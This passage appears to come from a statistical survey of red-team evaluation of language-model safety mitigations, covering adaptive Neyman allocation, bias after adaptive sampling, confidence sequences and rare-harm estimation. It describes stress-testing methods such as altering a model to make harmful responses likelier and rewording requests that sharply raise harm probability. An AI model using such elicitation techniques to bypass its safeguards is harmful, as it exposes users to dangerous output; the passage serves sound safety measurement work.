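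For a mitigation test, the surrogate could be the previous release or a smaller model from the same family. The team would sample several responses to each prompt, grade them automatically, and sort the prompts into strata by the share of harmful responses. Chang and colleagues found that closely related small models tend to fail on the same jailbreaks, which suggests that such predictions would carry over fairly well. The team would also have to score a sample of the target traffic to estimate each new stratum's target weight. If the strata are fixed before the test and the allocation is fixed too, poor predictions reduce the gain but do not bias the estimate.

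Predictions that are good at finding failures may not be the best for estimating a rate. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing test cases for 17 models that classify computer code. Measures of a model's uncertainty were good at finding its errors early, while measures based on its internal representations were more reliable for estimating its accuracy. Results also varied substantially among tasks and models. A team that already has a risk score for finding jailbreaks should therefore use data from an earlier test to check that the score separates prompts with high and low variance.

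Some evaluators already use two-stage allocation routinely. *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tested 304 models on 207,843 Chinese-language items divided into 22 dimensions of ability. The system first runs 5% of the items in each dimension to estimate the standard deviations, then applies the cost-adjusted version of Neyman's rule to the remaining budget. The pilot averages about 470 items per dimension, so an estimated variance of zero is much less likely than with a pilot of ten.

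Compared with running every item, ReLE cut the cost of testing by 70%, from $69,000 to $20,700, and its ranking of 50 models had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from the full collection. Running a random 30% of the items in each dimension would also cut the number of runs by 70%, but Fang and colleagues do not report how precise that would have been. Their result shows that a two-stage scheme can work at scale, but not how much of the saving comes from Neyman allocation.

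### From a single score to a mitigation's effect

These methods all estimate the average score of one system. Pairing turns a mitigation test into the same problem, because each prompt yields one number, the difference D between its two grades (−1, 0 or +1). The team only has to learn the standard deviation of D in each stratum.

TS-Neyman needs no change because its formula for the random draw works with any numerical outcome. The team replaces grades with values of D and counts pairs instead of runs.

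The formula of Shen and colleagues is for two possible outcomes, but the same calculation works for three. Let u be the number of pilot pairs in which only the unmitigated system failed, plus a small prior count. Let v be the same for pairs in which only the mitigated system failed, and let T be the total number of pairs plus all the prior counts. Under the standard extension of the beta distribution to three outcomes (the Dirichlet distribution), the expected variance of the next difference is

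[T(u + v) − (u − v)²] / [T(T + 1)].

Suppose the pilot in the three-stratum example has 30 pairs per stratum, and the correlation between paired grades is 0.4 as before. The prior counts are 0.5 for each kind of disagreement and 1 for agreement, so T is 32. The next table shows pilot results close to their expected values.

| Stratum | Only unmitigated fails / only mitigated fails | Plug-in variance | Formula above | True variance |
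|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.018 |
| Reworded | 6 / 0 | 0.160 | 0.178 | 0.190 |
| Multi-turn | 6 / 3 | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.294 |

A pilot of 30 plain requests has a 57% chance of showing no disagreement. The plug-in rule would then send no more pairs to plain requests, which make up 70% of the population. The formula instead gives the three strata shares of 48%, 41% and 11%, compared with the ideal 41%, 47% and 12%, which raises the variance by less than 2%. The pilot wastes no pairs, because the ideal allocation of a 600-pair budget would put at least 70 in every stratum.

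No published study appears to have tested adaptive Neyman allocation on the effect of a safety mitigation, and searches of papers posted since June 2025 found none. Safety evaluators who stratify may allocate prompts by stratum size alone, as Downey-Webb and colleagues did. All the gains reported above were measured when estimating a single model's accuracy or error rate, so expecting similar gains for mitigations is an extrapolation.

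*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents the most similar method, SOLD, which checks model updates. It uses the same three-valued difference between an old and a new version, but for correct answers instead of harmful ones. An automated judge predicts the difference on every prompt, and human labels correct the predictions. SOLD chooses one prompt at a time for labelling and stops once it can decide whether the new version is better, worse or about the same. On two question-answering datasets, it needed fewer labels than every alternative tested.

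Neyman allocation was one of those alternatives, and in simulations it needed *more* labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. It rarely selects prompts about which the judge is confident, so their labels get large inverse-probability weights. SOLD's statistical test must allow for the possibility that one of these labels contradicts the judge and greatly changes the estimate. This problem affects tests that weight labels this way and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It does not overturn the case for Neyman allocation when the budget is fixed and the estimate is an average within strata.

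SOLD also saves labels by skipping grading when both versions give the same final answer, since the difference is then zero. A red team testing a mitigation could do the same whenever both arms return an identical refusal, which could remove much of the grading in the plain stratum.

A team with records of a large paired test could measure how much adaptive sampling helps in tests of mitigations without new runs. The team would hide the grades, use each allocation rule to choose which pairs to reveal, and compare the estimates with the effect in the full data, as *TS-Neyman* did with the comment classifier's errors.

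## Estimates and confidence intervals after adaptive sampling

Adaptive sampling uses each grade twice, to choose the next runs and to estimate the effect. This can bias the estimate even if the team draws every prompt fairly. The usual 95% interval also loses its 95% coverage if the team keeps checking it and stops when it looks convincing. Both problems have good remedies, but most require the team to set or record something before it sees the grades.

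### How an ordinary average becomes biased

Suppose one cell has a true harmful-output rate of 0.10. The team starts with ten pilot runs. If no response is harmful, it drops the cell; otherwise, it adds 90 runs. It then reports the share of harmful responses among all the runs in the cell.

| Pilot result | Probability | Total runs | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful response | 35% | 10 | 0 |
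| At least one | 65% | 100 | 0.105 |

The expected estimate is 0.35 × 0 + 0.65 × 0.105, or 0.069. If a pilot estimate is too low by chance, the team never corrects it, but if it is too high, the later runs reduce the error. A larger second stage makes the bias slightly worse because the extra runs never go to the cells with low pilot estimates. With an unlimited second stage, the expected estimate would be 0.065.

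Wald's identity, a standard result about sums with a random number of terms, gives the direction of the bias. Let N be the number of runs in a cell, which may depend on earlier grades, and let p̂ be the observed share of harmful responses. The expected number of harmful responses is p times the expected number of runs, and rearranging this gives

E[p̂] − p = −Cov(p̂, N)/E[N].

The average is too low when a higher observed rate leads to more runs. Neyman allocation assigns more runs as the observed rate rises toward one half and fewer as it rises past one half, so it tends to push estimated rates away from one half.

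The bias is much smaller if the rule never leaves a cell with too few runs. If the team in the example sent ten more prompts after a pilot that showed no harm, the expected estimate would be 0.086. With a pilot of 30 runs and a second stage of about 170, scaled by the estimated standard deviation, the bias is about −0.005. Most of this bias comes from the 4% of pilots that show no harm.

The bias doesn't cancel between the arms. If the team applies the original dropping rule to reworded requests in both arms, the expected estimates are 0.292 without the mitigation and 0.069 with it, so the expected difference is −0.224 instead of −0.20. The rule exaggerates the benefit because it drops the safer arm more often.

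Stopping a whole test early also exaggerates the effect. Suppose the true average effect is −0.02 and the standard error of its estimate after 600 runs is 0.0133. The team stops at that point if the ordinary 95% interval lies entirely below zero, and otherwise adds 600 runs. It stops early in 32% of tests, and the average estimate in those tests is −0.035, which overstates the benefit by about three quarters. The average estimate over all tests is −0.022, so the overall bias is modest.

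### A fixed weight for each stage

In a two-stage test, weights fixed in advance, as in the method of Shen and colleagues, remove the allocation bias completely. Let τ̂₀ be the stratified estimate from the pilot alone, τ̂₁ the stratified estimate from the second-stage runs alone, and λ the pilot's weight. The combined estimate is

τ̂ = λτ̂₀ + (1 − λ)τ̂₁.

The pilot has a fixed design, so τ̂₀ is unbiased. The second-stage run counts are fixed once the pilot ends, and the new runs are independent of the pilot, so τ̂₁ is also unbiased whatever the pilot showed. A weighted sum of the two estimates is therefore unbiased if the weights are constants that add up to 1.

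The ordinary average also combines the two stages, but with a weight that depends on the pilot's result. In the version with ten extra runs, the pilot supplies half the data if its result is harmless and a tenth otherwise, so low pilot results get more weight. If λ is instead fixed at 0.1, the expected estimate is 0.090 after a harmless pilot and 0.105 after any other. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.10.

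This argument fails if the team drops a cell, because τ̂₁ then has no data there. Every cell needs at least one new run in the second stage, and at least two if the team wants to estimate the variance from those runs.

Let A be the variance of the pilot estimate and B the expected variance of the second-stage estimate. The variance of the combination is

λ²A + (1 − λ)²B.

There is no covariance term, because the expected value of τ̂₁ is the same after every pilot. The best weight is λ = B/(A + B). Nobody knows A and B in advance, so Shen and colleagues average them over a prior distribution and choose the pilot size and λ together. A poor choice makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

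In the three-stratum example with paired runs, the pilot uses 30 pairs per stratum, or 15% of the 600-pair budget. If λ equals that fraction, 0.15, and the second stage follows the ideal shares, the variance is 3% above that of an ideal allocation of all 600 pairs. Discarding the pilot puts the variance 18% above that ideal, which makes the interval about 8% wider. However, the team can then use the ordinary interval for a stratified sample.

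The method also works with several batches if each batch's weight is fixed in advance. It becomes impractical when the sampling rule updates after every run, because a single run cannot provide an estimate for every stratum.

### Turning each run into an unbiased estimate

When the sampling rule updates continuously, statisticians compute a score from each run that is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the overall average effect. Kato, Ishihara and colleagues (2021) developed this score in *Efficient Adaptive Experimental Design for Average Treatment Effect Estimation* for experiments in which subjects arrive one at a time. In *Confidence Horizons*, Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) define a separate score for each arm, for any number of arms. Treating each stratum as an arm and summing the scores with the target weights adapts the method to red-team tests.

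With paired runs, the calculation has four steps.

1. From earlier pairs, compute a predicted effect d̂ₖ for every stratum and a probability πₖ of choosing that stratum next.
2. Draw a stratum j at random with these probabilities, and record them.
3. Send a new prompt from stratum j to both arms and observe the difference D between the grades.
4. Compute the score ψ = Σₖ wₖd̂ₖ + (wⱼ/πⱼ)(D − d̂ⱼ).

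Each new pair gets a score that is the sum of two terms. The first term is the current prediction of the average effect. The second is the prediction error for that pair, multiplied by the target weight of its stratum and divided by the stratum's sampling probability. The final estimate is the average of all the scores.

In the example, suppose the predictions are exactly right, so the first term is −0.062. The team draws a reworded request, which has a target weight of 0.25 and a sampling probability of 0.47, a ratio of 0.53. If only the unmitigated system fails, D is −1, the prediction error is −0.80, and the score is −0.062 − 0.53 × 0.80, or −0.49. If the two grades agree, D is 0, the prediction error is +0.20, and the score is −0.062 + 0.53 × 0.20, or +0.04.

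To see why the score is unbiased, let τₖ be the true effect in stratum k. The team draws that stratum with probability πₖ, and the expected prediction error there is τₖ − d̂ₖ. The expected correction is

Σₖ πₖ · (wₖ/πₖ) · (τₖ − d̂ₖ) = Σₖ wₖτₖ − Σₖ wₖd̂ₖ.

The sampling probabilities cancel in the expectation. Adding the first term of the score cancels the predictions too, which leaves Σₖ wₖτₖ, the average effect. The score is therefore unbiased no matter how bad the predictions are or how the team chose the probabilities, as long as every probability is above zero.

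For unpaired runs, the team draws a cell instead of a stratum. The first term becomes Σₖ wₖ(p̂ₖ₁ − p̂ₖ₀). The correction for the chosen cell is (w/π)(Y − p̂), which is added if the run used the mitigation and subtracted if it didn't.

Better predictions reduce the variance. Predicting zero everywhere turns the method into plain inverse-probability weighting. In the three-stratum example with ideal sampling probabilities, predicting zero raises the variance by only 3% for paired runs, because most of their differences are zero, but by 28% for unpaired runs.

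The predictions must come only from earlier runs. Suppose the team starts with predictions of zero, sees the first difference D in stratum j, and updates d̂ⱼ to D before computing the score. The prediction error is then zero, so the score is wⱼD. With sampling probabilities of 41%, 47% and 12%, the score's expected value is −0.027 instead of −0.062. Predictions from the complete data cause a subtler version of this problem, because each grade also influenced which later runs the team made.

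### Recording the sampling probabilities

The score divides by the probability that applied when the team chose the run. The stratum's final share of the test can't replace that probability, so the software has to save the probabilities as the test proceeds.

Some of the allocation rules in the previous section don't give every stratum a known, positive probability of being chosen. A greedy rule gives the stratum with the largest gain a probability of one and the others zero. The random draws in TS-Neyman give each stratum a positive probability, but the algorithm never calculates it. Since the draws are independent, this probability is a one-dimensional integral that the team could compute numerically before every run.

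Choosing the probabilities explicitly is easier. The formula in the previous section for the expected variance of the next difference gave shares of 48%, 41% and 11% after a typical pilot. A team can draw the next stratum using these shares as probabilities and update them as grades arrive.

The probabilities also need a floor. If the probability for plain requests fell to 0.01, the ratio of their weight to their probability would be 70. One disagreement on a plain request would then shift the average of 600 scores by about 0.12, nearly twice the true effect. With a floor of 0.10, it would shift the average by about 0.012.

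Cook, Mishler and Ramdas (2023), in *Semiparametric Efficient Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, build such a floor into the two-arm design. They keep each arm's probability between 1/k and 1 − 1/k, where k starts small and may grow during the experiment. Setting k to 2 forces an even split. The floor must fall slowly enough relative to the rate at which the variance estimates converge, but Cook and colleagues acknowledge that experimenters cannot observe that rate. A red team with a budget of a few hundred runs can avoid this problem by keeping the floor constant.

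### Why the average of dependent scores is nearly normal

An ordinary 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent errors is roughly normally distributed. Scores from an adaptive test are not independent, since earlier grades determine later predictions and probabilities. But each score has the right expected value given everything that came before it, so its expected error is zero, like the expected gain from a fair bet. Gamblers can change their stakes after every toss of a fair coin and still expect to gain nothing on the next one. A running total of such errors is a martingale.

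The martingale central limit theorem extends the normal approximation to these sums. It requires that the average variance of the errors, given the past, settles at a fixed value, and that no single error is large enough to dominate the sum. The floor on the sampling probabilities takes care of the second requirement. The interval is then the average score plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the scores, divided by the square root of their number. (If prompts come in families of near-duplicates, each family should supply one score.)

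The first requirement is that the allocation rule meet a condition that *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* (Sengupta, Khamaru and colleagues, 2025) calls design stability. The strong form requires the assignment probabilities to converge to a fixed value, while the weak form requires only that the averages of their inverses converge. Efron's biased coin design, a classic method for keeping two groups equal in size, satisfies only the weak form. A rule that settles on a share of 10% or 40% for a stratum, depending on luck in the first few runs, satisfies neither. The variance of its estimate depends on which share it reached, so a single normal distribution does not describe the errors across repeated tests.

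Sengupta and colleagues analyse a fixed list of units with fixed outcomes, so their method suits conclusions about a known set of prompts. Their intervals tend to be too wide because the exact variance depends on how each unit's two outcomes are related, and those outcomes are never both observed in an unpaired experiment.

Ordinary averages can also be valid in large samples. *Efficient Statistical Estimation for Sequential Adaptive Experiments with Implications for Adaptive Designs* (Zhang and van der Laan, 2025) replaces the separate assignment probabilities with their average over the experiment. The method requires only that this average stay above a positive minimum and converge, so a few runs with a probability of zero do not invalidate it. If strata are the only information about the units and the prediction for each cell is its observed share of harm, the correction is zero and the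 estimator reduces to the weighted difference of ordinary averages. The large-sample guarantee of TS-Neyman also applies to ordinary averages. The bias in the worked example arose because the rule could permanently stop sampling a cell.

### What attaining the efficiency bound means

Economists Jinyong Hahn, Keisuke Hirano and Dean Karlan started this line of work in 2011 with a two-stage design. It uses a first group of subjects to estimate the best assignment probabilities, then applies them to a second group. In large samples, the resulting estimate is as precise as if the experimenters had known the best probabilities from the start. They must choose both group sizes in advance.

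In a paper first posted in 2020, Kato and colleagues updated the probabilities after every subject and used the martingale argument to prove that the final estimate still attains the efficiency bound. Their proof assumes that outcomes are bounded, that the probabilities stay above a fixed positive limit, and that each outcome arrives immediately. Cook and colleagues relaxed the first two conditions by requiring only bounded variances and applying the limit to the allocation that the rule eventually reaches.

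Li and Simchi-Levi (2026) later showed, in *Semiparametric Efficiency in Sequential Experiments*, that the precision of any design that can't see future outcomes cannot exceed the efficiency bound for a fixed experiment with the same average assignment probability for each kind of unit. This result holds for regular, locally unbiased estimators. Adaptive sampling can therefore approach the precision of the best fixed allocation but, in large samples, cannot beat it.

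Li and Simchi-Levi also show that their designs can approach the bound with a number of batches that grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. A red team can therefore revise its allocation a few times, at planned points, and still get most of the benefit. These revisions are easier to audit than an allocation that changes after every grade.

An estimator "attains" the bound if its variance, multiplied by the sample size, approaches the bound as the sample grows. At any particular sample size, the two may still differ. *Optimistic Algorithms for Adaptive Estimation of the Average Treatment Effect* (Neopane, Ramdas and Singh, 2025) examines this difference and shows that the variance of each score includes a term for the error in its prediction, which is large early in the test.

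By a rough calculation, with C cells, T runs and ideal sampling probabilities throughout, the prediction errors raise the variance above the bound by a fraction of about (C − 1) ln T/T. This is about 10% for 300 unpaired runs in six cells and about 4% for 300 pairs in three strata. Errors in the sampling probabilities raise the variance further. Because undersampling an arm raises it more than oversampling does, the algorithm of Neopane and colleagues starts near an even split and moves toward the estimated Neyman split only as the evidence rules out more even splits.

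Confidence intervals can also be too narrow. In simulations by Zhang and van der Laan, nominal 95% intervals under standard adaptive Neyman allocation contained the true effect only 92.0% to 92.9% of the time, at sample sizes from 1,250 to 3,250. When they replaced the estimated standard errors with the actual spread of the estimates over 5,000 simulations, coverage rose to between 94.4% and 95.1%. The normal approximation was therefore adequate, and the estimated standard errors were roughly 10% too small. In the simulations in *Longitudinal Adaptive Experimental Design for Learning Multiple Target Estimands* (2026), coverage was between 93.0% and 96.8% with samples of 1,000 to 4,000.

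A red team with a few hundred runs has less data than any of these simulations, and its grades may be more skewed. It should simulate grades at plausible rates, run its own allocation rule on them, and check how often the interval contains the true effect. The two-stage estimator with a fixed weight is attractive for small budgets because it is exactly unbiased at any sample size, although its interval still relies on a normal approximation.

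### Why repeated looks break an ordinary interval

A 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect when the sample size is fixed in advance. If the mitigation has no effect, a team that checks the interval after every batch and stops as soon as it excludes zero has more than a 5% chance of a false finding. The chance is 14% with five equally spaced checks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. Cook and colleagues note that it approaches 100% if the team keeps checking indefinitely.

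This problem affects a test with fixed shares just as much as one with adaptive allocation. Valid sampling probabilities and unbiased scores don't solve it.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true effect. The team can therefore check the results after every run, stop for any reason, or extend a test it had meant to end. Cook and colleagues combine confidence sequences with the adaptive score, so the team can also change its allocation during the test. The interval remains valid when the team stops early, but the estimate at its centre still tends to exaggerate the effect.

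Some confidence sequences hold exactly at every sample size. They rely on a known limit on the scores, so a low floor on the sampling probabilities makes them wide. Others use a large-sample approximation that starts at a chosen first look. These are narrower, but the first look must come late enough for the approximation to hold.

### Paying only for the looks a team can use

A confidence sequence protects against looks at any sample size, however large, but a red team has a limited budget and will never make most of them. Mathis and Waudby-Smith therefore propose confidence horizons, which hold from a first look at sample size m up to a maximum of Δm. After t observations, the half-width is

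σ̂ · (m/t)^q · c/√m,

where σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of a score. The constant q sets how the error allowance is spread over the test, and c depends on q, Δ and the confidence level. The team must choose m, Δ and q in advance.

To find c, Mathis and Waudby-Smith replace the running total of the errors with Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. They calculate how far it is likely to stray between the first look and the last. At q = 1/2, the interval's width is always the same multiple of the ordinary interval's, whereas at q = 1 it starts very wide and ends much closer to the ordinary width. Both versions remain valid for the adaptive design of Kato and colleagues.

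These choices have older counterparts in group sequential designs, which are common in clinical trials. The team plans a small number of looks at the data and calculates the interval for each. Pocock's design corresponds to q = 1/2 and the O'Brien–Fleming design to q = 1. Mathis and Waudby-Smith prove that both remain valid for martingale data, so both can also be used with adaptive Neyman allocation.

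The next table compares half-widths in the three-stratum example for paired runs with the ideal allocation. The first look comes at 300 runs, and the budget is 1,200. The confidence sequence uses a boundary that Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1970.

| Type of interval | 300 runs | 600 runs | 1,200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, valid for one planned look | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
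| Confidence sequence, no limit on looks | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Confidence horizon, q = 1/2 | 0.051 | 0.036 | 0.025 |
| Confidence horizon, q = 1 | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| Four planned looks, O'Brien–Fleming | 0.076 | 0.038 | 0.019 |

At the full budget, the confidence sequence is 55% wider than the ordinary interval and would need about 2.4 times as many runs to match its width. The horizon interval with q = 1 is 14% wider than the ordinary interval and would need about 31% more runs. Four planned looks widen the final interval by 3%.

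The true effect in this example is −0.062, so an interval with a half-width of 0.051 has about a 72% chance of excluding zero at the first look. With the q = 1 horizon, the chance is about 12% at that look and about 93% by 600 runs. The q = 1/2 horizon therefore suits a team that hopes to stop very early, and q = 1 suits one that expects to use most of its budget.

In a simulated adaptive experiment with six arms, Mathis and Waudby-Smith could distinguish the best two arms after about 800 observations using a confidence horizon, but could not do so even at the limit of 1,500 using a confidence sequence. They also found that group sequential designs are somewhat more likely to detect a real effect by the end of the test, while confidence horizons detect it sooner on average. For a red team that already revises its allocation in a few batches, it makes sense to look at the results only between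 batches and use a group sequential interval.

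## When harmful outputs are rare

The lowest harmful-output rate in the three-stratum example is 1%, but commercial models now do better than that in many categories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests across 16 policy areas. The harmful-output rate (100% minus the harmless-response rate) was 5.33% without a system prompt and 0.47% with the one used on the company's consumer site. For child safety requests, the rates were 0.10% and 0.02%. Reliably detecting a drop as large as the overall one takes about 180 runs per arm, compared with about 14,700 for the child safety drop.

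Some harm categories have harmful-output rates at or near zero even on hard prompts. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers eight harm categories, using conversations that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI introduced this test because its models had nearly stopped failing the standard ones, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol's harmful-output rate ranged from 0.3% for nonviolent crime to 23.5% for gore, and three earlier models had a rate of zero for hate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of attempts to override its instructions, so a further mitigation could barely improve its result on that test.

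### How many runs a rare harm needs

For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of independent runs in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)².

If a mitigation cuts the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, n is about 470,000. On average, that many runs produce 47 harmful responses without the mitigation and 24 with it. These counts are nearly the same for any mitigation that halves a small rate, so each arm needs about 47/p₀ runs, or 47 million at a starting rate of one in a million. Stronger mitigations are easier to detect, but detecting a 90% reduction from 1 in 10,000 still takes roughly 107,000 runs per arm.

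Pairing may not help much. The intraclass correlation r, the share of the variance that lies between prompts, cannot exceed the highest probability of harm for any single prompt. If no prompt produces harm more than 1% of the time in either arm, the correlation between paired grades is at most 0.01, and pairing saves at most about 1% of the runs. Repeating prompts also loses little precision in this case, since ten runs per prompt have a design effect of at most 1.09. If the harm comes from a few prompts that often produce it, pairing helps and repeats add little information.

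### What a clean result establishes

Suppose 1,000 independent runs produce no harmful response. If the true rate of harmful responses is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. *SignalCount* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to counting matching documents in a collection, puts this probability at about 1 in 23,000 for a rate of 1%. For a rate of 0.3%, the probability is 5%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper limit on the true rate. In general, when n runs produce no harmful response, the limit is about 3/n.

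A system with a true harmful-output rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of producing no harmful outputs in 1,000 runs. To bring the 95% upper limit down to that rate, a team needs about 30,000 runs with no harmful outputs. If neither arm produces a harmful output in 1,000 runs each, the mitigation's effect could be anywhere between −0.37 and +0.37 percentage points at 95% confidence. These limits assume independent runs. If the 1,000 runs came from 100 prompts sent ten times each, up to 3% of all such prompts could still produce a harmful response every time.

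The normal-approximation interval fails here because its width depends on the estimated variance p̂(1 − p̂). If a test finds no harmful responses, that estimate is zero and so is the interval's width. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, this happens in 37% of tests with 10,000 runs, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time. Published results show similar problems. Anthropic reports the child safety figures as 99.90% ± 0.15% and 99.98% ± 0.05%, so both intervals extend above 100%. Three other Claude models score 100% without a system prompt, and those scores are reported without an interval.

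The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids these errors by using exact binomial probabilities. For one harmful response in 1,000 runs, the interval is 0.003% to 0.56%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to harmful outputs and notes its main weakness, a lower limit that stays at zero until a harmful response appears.

Rare harm also makes it hard to learn an allocation. Estimating a stratum's standard deviation to within about 10% takes roughly 25 harmful responses, or 250,000 runs at a rate of 1 in 10,000. A team that has come this far already has about half the data it needs in the unmitigated arm to detect a halving of the rate. (With a small pilot, the plug-in rule is likely to starve the stratum altogether.)

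If a team expects to find no harmful responses, allocating runs in proportion to the target weights is better than Neyman allocation. When no stratum produces a harmful response, the 95% upper limit on an arm's overall rate is about 3 times the largest value of wₖ/nₖ, because all the undetected harm could lie in the stratum with the fewest runs for its weight. In the three-stratum example, 600 runs with no harmful responses give a limit of 0.5% under proportional allocation and 1.05% under equal allocation.

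### Severity weights

The average effect counts every harmful response equally, although helping someone build a weapon is far worse than writing an insult. Suppose the example had a fourth stratum, weapons requests, with 5% of the traffic taken from the plain requests, and the mitigation cut its harmful-output rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Neyman allocation would give this stratum 3 of the 1,200 runs. When harm is rare, a stratum's share of the runs is roughly proportional to its weight times the square root of its harmful-output rate, so a rate 100 times lower means a tenth as many runs.

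The team can change this by giving each stratum a severity weight vₖ for how bad one harmful response there is compared with one elsewhere. The team then estimates Σ wₖvₖ(pₖ₁ − pₖ₀), and the best number of runs in a cell is proportional to wₖvₖ times the cell's standard deviation. The next table keeps a severity weight of 1 for the other three strata.

| Severity of a weapons response | Weapons runs, of 1,200 | Standard error of the weighted effect |
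|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 213 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 821 | 0.036 |

At a severity of 1,000, weapons requests take 68% of the runs but contribute only 4% of the weighted effect of −0.064. A stratum's contribution to the effect is proportional to its rate, while its contribution to the noise is proportional to the square root of its rate, so rare strata add much more noise than signal. The standard error in the last row is also misleading, because about 94% of such tests would produce no harmful weapons response, and a single such response in the unmitigated arm would shift the estimate by −0.10, more than the true effect.

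Severity weights therefore put more runs where harm would be more severe, but 1,200 runs are still too few to estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000. Like target weights, severity weights need to be fixed before the results are known.

### Choosing the question

The average effect measures how many fewer harmful responses users will see. Someone deciding whether to rely on the mitigation may instead want to know what fraction of the harm it removes, or whether it barely works in some category. The team cannot use statistics to choose among these questions, which lead to very different tests. The table uses the four-stratum example without severity weights. In the worst-stratum rows, the team does not know in advance which stratum is worst, so it allocates samples to estimate all four effects with equal precision.

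| Quantity | True value | Share of runs for weapons requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | −6.2 points | 0.2% |
| Relative reduction in the overall rate | 52% | 0.2% |
| Smallest absolute effect in any stratum | −0.005 points (weapons) | 0.02% |
| Smallest relative reduction in any stratum | 17% (multi-turn) | 99.5% |

The absolute version of the worst-stratum effect is a poor measure when harm is rare. An absolute reduction can't exceed the starting rate, so the stratum with the rarest harm will usually look worst even if the mitigation eliminates that harm completely. The relative version avoids this problem, but estimating it would use nearly the whole budget on weapons requests, and 1,200 runs would still be far too few.

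The best estimation method also depends on which errors matter more. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compare ways of estimating how often a small model's top choice for the next token is one particular rare token. Some methods often return exactly zero, which makes the usual scoring formulas infinite, so Parulekar and Liu devised a score that stays finite and lets the user set the penalty for underestimates. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized roughly equally, their new method beat the strongest alternative on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, that alternative could win because it tended to overestimate. Safety auditors might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, but a team choosing between two mitigations might not.

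### Sampling from a version more prone to harm

Importance sampling finds rare outputs by drawing from a different distribution and correcting for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to the probability that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. They alter the model so that harmful responses become more likely, draw k responses from the altered version, and calculate

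(1/k) Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model writes x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered version does.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response with probability 1 in 10,000, and the altered model makes each harmful response 1,000 times as likely, which raises the total probability to 1 in 10. About 50 of 500 responses drawn from the altered model are then harmful, and each counts as 0.001 of a harmful response to correct for the alteration. The estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 13% of its value. Ordinary sampling from the original model would need about 555,000 responses for the same precision.

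Real alterations make some harmful responses much more likely than others, so the savings are smaller. Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They first drew 10,000 ordinary responses per request as a reference. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. Importance sampling matched the reference estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

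The reference of 10,000 ordinary samples per request limits what this comparison can confirm. If a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the samples contain one on average, and Angell and colleagues left out requests whose samples contained none. Some of their estimates are far below one in a million, too low for these samples to check.

Importance sampling can also fail without warning. Suppose a tenth of the probability of harm in the example comes from a kind of response that the alteration makes ten times *less* likely. A sample of 500 would miss it 99.95% of the time, and the estimate would then be about 10% too low. In the remaining cases, one such response would raise the estimate to about 200 times the true value. The estimate is correct on average, but few individual tests would reveal the problem. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative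 Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. They also point out that Angell and colleagues need examples of the harmful behaviour to build the altered version, which may be rare too.

Yang and colleagues' own method doesn't need harmful examples. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. The tests used a model with about 120 million parameters and events that a program could verify, such as the presence of certain tokens. With 128 samples per estimate, the error at the 95th percentile was still a factor of about 16. Whether the method would work as well for harmful responses from a large model is unknown.

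Testing a mitigation requires one estimate with it and one without it. A team could get both from a single set of responses, by drawing them from an altered version of the model and calculating each response's probability under the mitigated and unmitigated systems. This would work whether the mitigation is a system prompt or a round of training. Some of the errors in the two estimates should cancel because they share the same responses, as in a paired design. Angell and colleagues estimated only single models, so nobody has shown how much this would reduce the number of responses needed.

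### How much rewording changes the risk

Angell and colleagues also had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of a harmful response was 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 0.28 with the riskiest rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful responses.

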